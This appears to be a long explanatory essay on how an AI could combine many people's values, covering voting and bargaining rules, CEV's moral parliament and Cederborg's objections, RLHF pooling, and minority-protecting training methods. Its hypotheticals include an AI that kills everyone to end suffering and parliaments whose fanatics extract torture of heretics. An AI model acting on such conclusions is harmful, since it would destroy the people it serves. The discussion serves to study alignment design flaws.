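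A stranger weakness of variance normalisation is that somebody who values only one outcome can outweigh everybody else. Suppose there are N outcomes, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. The standard deviation of his utilities is close to 1/√N, so rescaling turns his gap of 1 into a gap of about √N. Somebody who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half equally has rescaled utilities of 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If 99 other agents are like her and all dislike Bob's favourite, Bob outweighs them once √N passes 198, which takes about 39,000 outcomes. He outweighs eight billion such people once √N passes 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes. An AI that had to make 68 independent yes-or-no decisions about the future would have more combinations than that to choose from.

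This method gives everyone the same total spread, and Bob puts all of his on one outcome. It makes no difference whether that outcome is odd but harmless or a world in which everyone else suffers.

People can also imitate Bob. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about the same research, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and makes no one a dictator is vulnerable to lying. An AI that could read minds would catch someone who falsely claimed to care about only one outcome, but it would have no grounds for correcting someone who had changed her own values to make the claim true. Rescaling also doesn't stop people from gaining weight by copying themselves, because each copy gets a full scale of her own.

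### Delegates who bargain

Bargaining avoids the need to compare people's feelings, because each side decides for itself what a concession is worth. In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, a 2009 blog post, Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates trade support on different issues and then vote. A person who gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% would mostly live selfishly. But she might donate to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their other demands in exchange.

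An ordinary vote would let the egoists ignore the utilitarians, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, pointing out that such a lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority, whose votes might otherwise bring about something the majority hates.

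The forty could benefit from this. Suppose A is worth 10 to each of the sixty and nothing to the forty, while B is worth 10 to each of the forty and nothing to the sixty. A compromise C is worth 6.5 to each of the sixty and 5 to each of the forty. Adding up utility favours A, which totals 600 against 590 for C. But the delegates compare C with the lottery, which gives the sixty a 60% chance of 10, worth 6, and the forty a 40% chance of 10, worth 4. Both sides do better with C, so they have a reason to vote for it.

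If bargaining fails, each delegate votes for her own favourite, and the imagined lottery amounts to making a randomly drawn delegate dictator. Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from a random dictatorship because their delegates bargain before they vote. But the random dictatorship is still the disagreement point, which is the result each side expects without a deal and uses to measure its gains and losses. A side can get a better deal when the others fear that result more.

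Arbital adopts this parliament for CEV so that a minority can concentrate its influence on the issues it cares about most. Such trades work best when many issues are decided together. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can cycle, or make a series of choices that every delegate would exchange for another series. A single bargain over everything avoids this, but no human could work out the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, complain that the parliamentary approach is so underspecified that its behaviour is largely indeterminate.

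### Bargaining with people who want Hell

Copies also send delegates, so if one of the forty makes thirty copies of herself, the sixty's chance of winning the lottery falls from 60% to 46%. Cederborg pointed out a worse problem with the parliament, which Yudkowsky conceded in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023.

Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. Heaven then counts as 1, nothing as 0 and Hell as −100. Without a deal, each of the other 99% has a 1% chance of Hell and, if all the rest would choose Heaven for everybody, a 99% chance of Heaven. The expected value is

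0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so everyone else would give up the whole future in return for a promise that the AI won't build Hell.

A fraction p of the population can take everything once Hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as Heaven is good, so the smaller the group, the worse Hell must be. This threshold is 999 for one person in a thousand and about eight billion for a single person among eight billion.

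In Cederborg's version, the 1% are fanatics who think heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible, and they won't accept the world's resources instead of the punishment. If the worst punishment an AI could devise is worth −100,000 to a heretic, a 1% chance of it and a 99% chance of Heaven have an expected value of about −999 for her. She would do better with a guaranteed punishment worth −900, which is nine times as bad as the Hell in Yudkowsky's example. If the fanatics also prefer that guaranteed punishment to a 1% chance of the worst one, both sides gain from the deal, and the heretics' own delegates vote for the AI to torture them.

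One reader called this a case of Pascal's mugging, in which somebody extracts money by threatening something extremely bad but extremely unlikely. The reader argued that if there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person, the two punishments are about equally bad and the threat fails. A low enough limit would help. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the heretics would give up at most 2% of Heaven to avoid it. But Yudkowsky's example needs Hell to be only 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, and Cederborg replies that one chance in a hundred isn't remote. The figure of 1% for the fanatics isn't absurd either, given how many respondents in the survey on fanaticism wanted evil people to suffer forever, although most of them presumably don't think everyone else is evil.

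Bargaining from a random dictatorship rewards hatred even when nobody gets hurt. Cederborg imagines Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in exchange for extra resources. The crueller the punishment Steve wants, the more resources he gets. Cederborg also imagines two animal rights activists, Todd, who wants animals not to suffer, and Jeff, who wants to punish people who keep eating meat after learning the facts. Nobody can tell them apart in ordinary politics, but Jeff has far more influence than Todd in the parliament, so a movement made up almost entirely of people like Todd could end up pursuing Jeff's aims.

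Bostrom's original parliament largely avoids the problem, because moral theories seldom require that other theories do badly. Arbital's safeguards might prevent the worst results of CEV, since the project's contributors could veto a future that contained Hell. But the contributors are supposed to reject only what is too horrible in itself, so a future in which 1% of people own everything and nobody is tortured might pass.

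Yudkowsky accepts that the problem is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

Designers could choose a different disagreement point. If a majority vote decides whenever bargaining fails, a solid majority has no reason to bargain. If nothing happens when bargaining fails, nobody can use the AI to threaten anyone with Hell. For bargains of this kind the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

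(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here dᵢ is what person i gets without a deal. Changing the units of anyone's utility multiplies every product by the same amount, so the rule needs no common scale. Suppose the hundred agents are dividing a forest, and each agent's gain is the share that goes to her side. If the sixty get a share x, the product is x⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰, which is largest when x is 0.6. The forty therefore get 40% of the forest, whereas a vote would have given them none. Adding thirty copies of one of the forty would raise that side's share to 70/130, or 54%. Nash's rule considers only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as no deal would, so it also gives each person a veto.

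### Unanimity

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If an AI may act only when the result is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, it can't make any of the 49 worse off. A weaker Pareto requirement forbids the AI to choose an outcome when another would be better for everyone. This does little to protect the 49, because the AI may still choose an outcome in which they suffer if the 51 like no other outcome better.

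Copying an objector makes no difference under unanimity, since one objection already stops an act. But that also makes it very easy to stop every act. If each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to an act, the chance that nobody objects is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%.

People's objections aren't independent, but the fanatics can block an act even so. Suppose one of them thinks that a world in which heretics prosper is worse than the world as it is. An AI that cured everyone's cancer would then make him worse off by his own standards. It couldn't win his consent by punishing heretics, because they would object. With billions of people and many such convictions, the AI may be forbidden to act at all. Doing nothing can also cause harm, if people are dying of cancer or somebody else is about to build a less careful AI.

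Designers could let each person veto only what happens to herself, so that the fanatic has no say over a heretic's cure. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even modest control over one's own life can conflict with what everybody wants. In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. So an AI can't always respect both personal control and unanimous preferences when people care about how others live.

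### Separate shares

An AI could divide the world's resources equally and help each person use her share as she likes, instead of looking for one outcome that suits everybody. A minority of 40 people out of 100 would then be certain to get 40% of the total. Anyone who benefits less and less from each additional unit of resources would rather have 1% of the world than a 1% chance of ruling all of it.

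A commenter on the Arbital entry imagines being made dictator of the world tomorrow and trying to be fair. The dictator could divide everything equally among living humans or leave property as it is, and people could justifiably object to either. Economic growth would ease the conflict if people wanted only happy, normal lives, since even a small share of a very rich future would pay for one. But many people also care about the rest of the world. If the sixty clear their share of an old forest, someone who wants all of it left standing has lost 60% of what she wanted, and the climate is even harder to divide than a forest.

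If every new mind gets an equal share, copying is a way to acquire property. Thirty copies would raise B's holdings from 40% to 54% and cut each other person's share from 1% to about 0.77%. Dr Evil's trillion copies would own more than 99% of the world. Designers can prevent this by making copies split their original's share, as they might split a vote, but the copies would then be poor from the start.

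Equal shares don't stop the people who want Hell. In Yudkowsky's note, they can do 100 times as much harm with a given amount of resources as anyone else can do good. If they spend their 1% of the world creating and torturing minds that other people care about, the whole world is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to those other people, the same as in the parliament. Those people would again give up everything to make the torture stop. Division therefore needs limits on what people may do with their shares, and those limits have to come from somewhere else, such as a list of rights.

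Designers could also give shares to groups, so that a nation or a religious community could keep a way of life that its members can only have together. But each group may contain its own majority and minority, and a dissenter could be worse off inside the group than she was in the wider world. A right to leave with her share would help, unless the group had raised her never to want to leave.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

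Cederborg thinks that all AIs that do what a group wants have a more basic fault. Such an AI adopts preferences about how to treat each member of the group, including Steve, who here is an ordinary person and no longer wants anyone punished. Among billions of people, Steve has practically no influence over the preferences about him. Cederborg concludes that building any such AI, including any version of CEV, would put Steve in extreme danger, and that Steve should oppose it whatever aggregation rule it uses.

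An AI that cares what happens to people can be more dangerous to them than one that doesn't. Cederborg gives the example of an AI whose only aim is to reduce suffering. Somebody offers it resources if it leaves the solar system alone. An indifferent AI might accept, but this one refuses and kills everyone, because people would keep suffering if they lived. An AI that had adopted the fanatics' wish to punish Steve would have just as little reason to leave him alone.

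His remedy is to filter the preferences the parliament considers. It would ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it, and it would do the same for everyone else. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics. Cederborg presents this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI.

The claim about all group AIs is partly a matter of definition. A unanimity rule combines a group's values, yet it gives Steve complete control over what the AI does to him. Cederborg holds that an AI which gives individuals this sort of influence is no longer doing what a group wants, and he says the same of his own filtered parliament. Under that definition, no group AI could be a counterexample to the claim.

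Steve's influence isn't always negligible under other rules either. If the AI adds up utility and Steve would lose 1,000 units from some act, he outweighs 999 people who would gain one unit each. A million such people would outweigh him, and this is the kind of case that worries Cederborg. Its likelihood depends on how many people would still want Steve hurt after reflection. Today he has little influence over what strangers want for him, and he is mostly safe because few of them wish him harm. Cederborg's argument is strongest for someone who can't count on few people wishing them harm once everyone's wishes are extrapolated, or who belongs to a group that many people hate.

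The filter may let through a fanatic's wish to punish heretics to save their souls, because he would call this concern for their well-being. Most people would disagree, but the designers would have to build most people's understanding of well-being into the AI. The filter may also exclude too much. A woman who wants her attacker locked up has a preference about him that he doesn't approve of and that isn't for his own good. She could call it a preference about her own safety, but the fanatic could likewise call his a preference about living in a just world.

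The filter also covers only people already in the baseline population. In Cederborg's example, the AI punishes each heretic partly by creating new minds that she will care about and then torturing them. The filter misses a wish to create such minds because the wish isn't about anyone who exists yet. One reader suggested letting people delete all knowledge of their existence from other minds, and forbidding any outcome that includes someone without her consent. Cederborg answered that the fanatics' hatred isn't personal, and that their morality would still require punishing any heretics who existed. The consent rule would also protect created minds, but only if the AI applied it to them.

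Even a perfect filter would leave the hundred agents disagreeing about the old forest, because their preferences about it aren't about any of the agents. They would still need one of the other rules to decide what happens to the forest. The table assumes that each copy has the same standing as anyone else.

| Rule | Protection of minorities | Resistance to copies | Resistance to hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
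| Summed utility | Good when they have much more to lose | Weak | Weak if the hostile agents are numerous or care intensely |
| Range normalisation | Good only if the loss is large compared with everything else they care about | Weak | Fair, but people who dread Hell lose influence over other matters |
| Variance normalisation | Best for people who care about very few outcomes | Weak | Very weak, because Bob can outvote billions |
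| Parliament with a random dictator as disagreement point | Good on the issues they care about most | Weak | Very weak, because 1% can take everything |
| Nash bargaining from inaction | A share in proportion to numbers, and a veto | Weak for shares, strong for vetoes | Strong against threats, weak against obstruction |
| Unanimity | Complete against harmful acts, none against harmful inaction | Strong | Strong against threats, very weak against obstruction |
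| Equal shares | A secure share, but no say outside it | Weak unless copies live on the original's share | Weak without limits on how people use their shares |
| Cederborg's filter, added to another rule | Good for their persons, none for their wider aims | Strong on preferences about other people | Good for existing people, weak for minds created later |

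## What happens to minorities when AI systems learn from many people

Developers already combine many people's values when they train chatbots, though they seldom call it voting. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a single reward function to all their choices, which scores each answer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

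The fitting step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a rater is assumed to pick A with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

and the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose each of the hundred agents compares A with B once. A wins 60 comparisons, and the best fit puts it ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A single rater who couldn't make up her mind and picked A 60% of the time would produce the same gap. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical" user. The model has no place for disagreement, so the forty appear in it only as that user's hesitation.

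In the training step, the chatbot earns the most reward by always answering A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this happens however small the majority is. A 51 to 49 split still gives A the higher score, though only by 0.04.

In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with. If that model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has weight λ, training changes the odds of A to (60/40)^(1/λ). With λ at 1, the chatbot answers A 60% of the time, which happens to match the population. With λ at 0.1, it answers A 98% of the time. How often the forty hear their own view therefore depends on a setting that engineers may have chosen for other reasons.

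### Duplicated answers and duplicated raters

With more than two answers, pooled training doesn't always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this is also the order of the answers' average win rates.

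Suppose there is a third answer, C. Sixty agents rank the answers A, B, C; twenty rank them B, A, C; ten rank them B, C, A; and ten rank them C, B, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 80 to 20, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. B loses to A but beats C by 90 to 10, for an average of 65%, so A gets the highest score. Suppose the dataset instead contains three nearly identical versions of C. A's average rises to (60 + 3 × 80)/4 = 75%, but B's rises to (40 + 3 × 90)/4 = 77.5%. The chatbot switches to B, although the hundred agents and their preferences are the same as before.

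Language models often write the answers that raters compare, so it is easy to produce near-duplicates by accident. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard way of fitting rewards is sensitive to near-duplicates. Their remedy gives an answer less weight the more it resembles other answers. If each version of C counts for a third, A leads again by 70 to 65. They also tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, using some language models to write the answers and others to rate them. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

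The same discount is unfair to people who happen to agree, whereas an answer has no claim to a say.

But weighting the answers doesn't correct for duplicated raters. Pooled training counts comparisons, not people, so a rater who submits 31 comparisons while everyone else submits one has as much influence as if she had made 30 copies of herself. Gölz and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that every user supplies the same number of comparisons, which a real developer would have to enforce. False-name-proof voting rules help little because they mostly decide at random, so the developer needs to know who the raters are.

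Automated raters are the closest thing in current practice to Dr Evil's archive. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a short list of principles and a language model judges answers against them. The model can produce a million comparisons as easily as a thousand. The extra comparisons measure more precisely how the model interprets the principles, but they don't add anyone's values to the dataset.

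### How much welfare pooling can lose

Comparisons contain some information about how strongly people feel, because people waver more between answers they like about equally. If one rater compared the same two answers many times, her choices would reveal the gap in how much she likes them. Pooling different raters' choices loses much of this information. For example, two raters together might pick answer A 60% of the time. If each picks it 60% of the time, their average gap is 0.41. If one picks it 99.99% of the time and the other 20.01%, their average gap is 3.9, but the pooled data are the same. A rater's gap grows without limit as she approaches certainty, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the average in every such case.

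Gölz and colleagues calculate how much worse off this can leave users on average. They assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and use a number β to represent how reliably users pick the answer they prefer. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

For example, suppose β is 5 and, of 100 agents, twenty value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other eighty value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the twenty nearly always pick it, while the eighty pick the other answer only about 62% of the time, because they hardly care. The special answer therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08, but the pooled data look the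 same as if nobody preferred anything. With a hundred answers to choose from, a developer would be unlikely to find the one that matters so much to the twenty.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many answers. This is about 2.5 for β = 5. RLHF does worse than this bound, though never worse than its square, as long as the chatbot may move any distance from its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

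When the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In an example constructed by Gölz and colleagues, the pooled reward favors a tiny minority's preferred answer. Let β be 10. Nearly everybody values answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Two people in ten thousand value b at 1 and the others at 0. The original model almost never gives c, so training can only choose between a and b, and a is worth about 500 times as much as b on average. But nearly all the comparisons in the dataset pit a or b against c, which almost always wins. The minority's choices raise b's win rate against c to 0.025%, while a's is 0.022%. The fit therefore gives b the higher score, and the chatbot learns to say b.

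Theorists built these worst cases to find the limits of a method, and nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot loses this much. But the cases do undermine the idea that pooled training is a rough form of majority rule, because it can follow the majority or a minority depending on which answers the developer happened to ask about. A good average doesn't protect the forty either. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it always picks A when A and B are the only answers.

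### Averaging people's moral weights

Another way to learn from many people is to model each person separately and then average the models. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, millions of people chose what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed describing each participant by a list of weights on features of the outcomes, and averaging the lists. A car would score each outcome with the average weights and pick the outcome with the higher score. This amounts to adding up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If every list has the same overall size, nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers.

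In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculate how often a minority gets its way when everyone's weights are averaged and the minority disagrees with the majority. They assume that everyone within each of the two groups agrees, and that the minority is a share α of the population, less than half. They also assume that each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and that the differences between the outcomes the car must choose from point in every direction equally often.

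Suppose the sixty care only about sparing the young and the forty care only about sparing pedestrians, so their arrows are at right angles. The average arrow gives youth a weight of 0.6 and pedestrians a weight of 0.4. When the groups disagree, the forty win only if the options differ more than 1.5 times as much on pedestrians as on youth. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, 33.7°, divided by the 90° between the two groups' arrows. That is 37%, slightly less than the minority's 40% share of the people.

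The shortfall grows as the groups move apart. At 150°, the forty win only 26% of disputes. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the arrows partly cancel, the remainder points in the majority's direction, and the forty win no disputes. Averaging therefore turns into majority rule in the cases where a minority most needs a compromise.

That assumes everyone is honest. The sixty can do better by exaggerating. If they claim to care about youth with a weight of 0.745 and to dislike sparing pedestrians with a weight of −0.667, the average weights become 0.447 for youth (0.6 × 0.745) and 0 for pedestrians (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.667). The car then does what the sixty really want every time. The forty can't improve on this by changing their own report, so the two reports form a pure equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its report and neither side randomises.

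Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. With a minority of 40%, an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than about 138°. At wider angles, each side always has a reason to change its report in response to the other.

Participants in the Moral Machine answered dilemmas and didn't report weights, and the theorem isn't evidence that any of them lied. People have little reason to lie in an online game. They would have more reason if real cars followed the results, and Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could do it without conspiring, as long as they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average.

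They consider two replacements. The first takes the median of each weight, which removes an individual's reason to lie but lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and uses her weights, which is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie. The usual complaint about the second is that it leaves too much of a momentous decision to chance.

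### Training for groups instead of a pool

Developers can stop the majority from overriding everyone else by maximising the satisfaction of whichever group is least satisfied. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method that does this, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. If the hundred agents form two groups and satisfaction is just the chance of getting one's favourite answer, then under this method the chatbot should give A half the time and B half the time, even if one group has ninety-nine agents and the other has one.

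Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally require developers to know who belongs to which group, and developers often don't. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, build on MaxMin-RLHF to find the groups from people's choices. They represent a society by several value systems instead of one, and assign each person to the system that fits her best. They want the systems to predict choices well but also to differ from one another, because otherwise each person could have a system of her own. They apply the method to data on how people choose train routes.

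This describes the hundred agents much better than an average does. A travel app could use it directly to suggest different trains to different people. But an AI can't decide what to do with a forest both groups share from two accurate value systems alone.

Kim and colleagues try to give each group influence in proportion to its size without identifying anybody. This is difficult because different populations can produce identical pairwise results. Their method uses the fact that the share of people who like an answer best can't be larger than the share who support it in its worst head-to-head contest. With the rankings of A, B and C above, A's worst result is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 10%. The method divides each figure by their sum, 110%, so the chatbot gives A about 55% of the time, B 36% and C 9%. These figures are fairly close to the true shares of first choices, which are 60%, 30%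 and 10%. When there are only two answers, the match is exact.

The method limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with less than half the population can't push its favourite above 50% if fewer than half of people support that answer in its worst contest. But near-duplicate answers are still a problem. If there are three versions of C, each has a worst result of 10%, and together they get 23% of the probability, although only ten of the hundred agents prefer C.

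Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's choice to a random film 78% of the time, but the worst-served group had no chance of getting its favourite. With the most proportional version of their method, people preferred the choice to a random film only 60% of the time, but the worst-served group's chance of getting its favourite was 49% of its share of the population.

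They then trained a small language model on 1,000 simulated people's preferences among ten colours. The proportional version beat the original model 62% of the time, while a standard method, direct preference optimisation, beat it 86% of the time. The group that the proportional version served worst got 9% of its share, but that group got practically nothing under the standard method. The differences were smaller in a test on more realistic prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. The authors call the results initial evidence, and the colour test suggests that outcomes are still far from proportional when there are many small groups.

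Users also might not want proportional answers. Suppose the hundred agents all use a chatbot that randomly answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Agents who hold A hear their view in 60% of conversations, and agents who hold B hear theirs in 40%, so the answer matches the user's view in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of conversations on average. Following majority rule and always answering A would raise this to 60%, but would be less fair to the forty agents who hold B. A chatbot that asked users what they thought could do better than either.

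### Giving everyone a tolerable policy

When an AI acts over time, people may care about its whole course of action. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) compare policies, complete rules for what to do in each situation. For each person, they measure what fraction of all possible policies that person likes less than the chosen one, so they don't need a common scale for how much people care.

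Two methods can protect minorities when an AI learns from many people. Under the proportional veto, any 40% of people, for example, can rule out roughly the 40% of policies they like least. Under quantile fairness, the AI looks for a policy that ranks as high as possible in everyone's ranking. However much people disagree, there is always a policy that each person likes at least as much as about 37% of the alternatives.

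The authors simulated an inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. The inspector acts for people who care about different warehouses and report losses on different scales. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the authors measured inequality by the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Adding up rewards gave 0.44 and almost ignored one person. Helping the worst-off person gave 0.29, because that rule also depends on the scales. Quantile fairness and a version of the Borda count each gave 0.02.

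These results come from a toy problem, and a policy's rank is a doubtful measure of harm. If most possible policies hurt Cederborg's 49%, a policy in the top half of their ranking could still hurt them. The fraction also depends on how the designers describe the options, because splitting one harmless action into ten similar ones creates many more harmless policies.

The rules respond differently to copying. The table shows how often an AI would choose A when the split between A and B is 60 to 40, and how often it would do so after one holder of B makes 30 copies of herself. It assumes that the AI can choose any probability of A and that people care only about that probability.

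| Rule | 60 for A, 40 for B | 60 for A, 70 for B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with no penalty, or Nash learning | 100% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' proportional method | 60% | 46% |
| Proportional veto | 60% | 46% |
| Training for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% | 50% |

The last two rules ignore copies because they don't count how many people have the same wishes, so adding a second person with those wishes changes nothing. For the same reason, one holder of B would get as much as ninety-nine holders of A, and a fanatic whose wishes nobody else shared would count as a group.

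### Who the raters are

All these methods protect only people whose preferences reach the dataset. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the people whose preferences train an ordinary chatbot as a small set of paid contractors, instructed by an even smaller set of the developer's employees, rather than its users or humanity as a whole. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported using about forty contractors. A group that size will usually include nobody from a minority of one in a thousand, so no aggregation rule can help that minority.

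The instructions raters receive matter as much as who the raters are. If the employees tell raters to prefer cautious answers, the choices of a rater who prefers bolder ones no longer measure her own view. In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that choosing the raters and the principles is a political decision that people mistake for an engineering one. He writes that a system that maximises raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

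Some developers have asked the public for input on AI. Alamdari and colleagues mention OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme and Meta's citizens' assembly on AI governance. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to training. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted statements on a website called Polis and voted on one another's.

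Polis identifies statements with support across different clusters of opinion, a method known as bridging. Suppose all sixty holders of A support one statement and none of the forty do, while 33 of the sixty and 22 of the forty support another. The first gets 60 votes and the second 55, but bridging ranks the second higher because more than half of each camp supports it. This protects the forty from principles that only the sixty want, but it doesn't help the forty get a principle that only they want, even one that protects them from the sixty.

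Bridging also rewards vagueness. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, list statements the exercise produced, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Both camps can vote for the first statement while disagreeing about what the right thing is. The language model that applies the principle then has to settle the disagreement in a way nobody voted on.

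### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't aggregate preferences in the first place. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference separated from those reasons is poor evidence of what matters to someone. A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate, because it is polite or because it agrees with her, and a pooled reward mixes these reasons together.

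They would instead give each AI system standards that suit its role, which everyone with a stake in the system negotiates and agrees to. An assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, much as a judge or a doctor follows professional norms. The holders of A and B could both accept an assistant that explains the case for clearing a forest and the case for leaving it, and then helps the user with whichever she chooses. The assistant wouldn't have to adopt either view.

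This works well if there are many AI systems with limited jobs, which is the future Tan and colleagues want. It helps less with the AI that manages the forest, because managing the forest well requires knowing whether to clear it. Somebody also has to decide who has a stake in the negotiation and what happens if the parties don't agree. If the developer can release the system anyway, the forty will accept almost any norm that is better for them than what the developer would have done alone.

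### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues keep the large group of participants but ask them a different question. A chatbot interviews each person about a difficult case, such as what an AI should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It tries to get past slogans to what the person would pay attention to when choosing. Someone who starts with "pro-choice" might end up wanting to help the girl make her own decision without imposing an agenda on her. Someone who starts with religious authority might end up wanting to help her find people with more life experience. These concerns conflict much less than the slogans do, and one answer could respect both.

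The chatbot writes each concern on a "values card". Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their judgements form a "moral graph", which links each value to the ones people consider wiser.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although the designers hadn't marked anyone as an expert. This is encouraging because a small group gained influence by persuading others rather than outnumbering them. But the participants were judging a process that had no consequences for them, since the researchers left training a model on the graph to later work. They might have felt differently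 about losing if an AI had acted on the result.

The method also relies on counting, but it counts judgements about which values are wiser, while an election counts preferences. Dr Evil's copies would all judge Dr Evil's values wiser, and the 95 agents who drank the drugged water would judge their own values wiser. The forty are better off than in an ordinary vote only if some of the sixty can recognise a wiser value than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach isn't the best one for situations that are basically power struggles.

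Neuman considers leaving out the participants. A language model has learned from the writing of rich and poor people and of many religions and nations, but has no class, race or income of its own to protect. He suggests that its judgements might approximate Rawls's veil of ignorance by including every identity instead of hiding them all, and calls this a "view from everywhere". He also gives the main reason for doubt, that the model may just average what it has read or repeat the moral language that its developers rewarded. In a training corpus, someone who published a thousand pages has more weight than someone who published one, and people who never wrote anything have none unless somebody else wrote about them.
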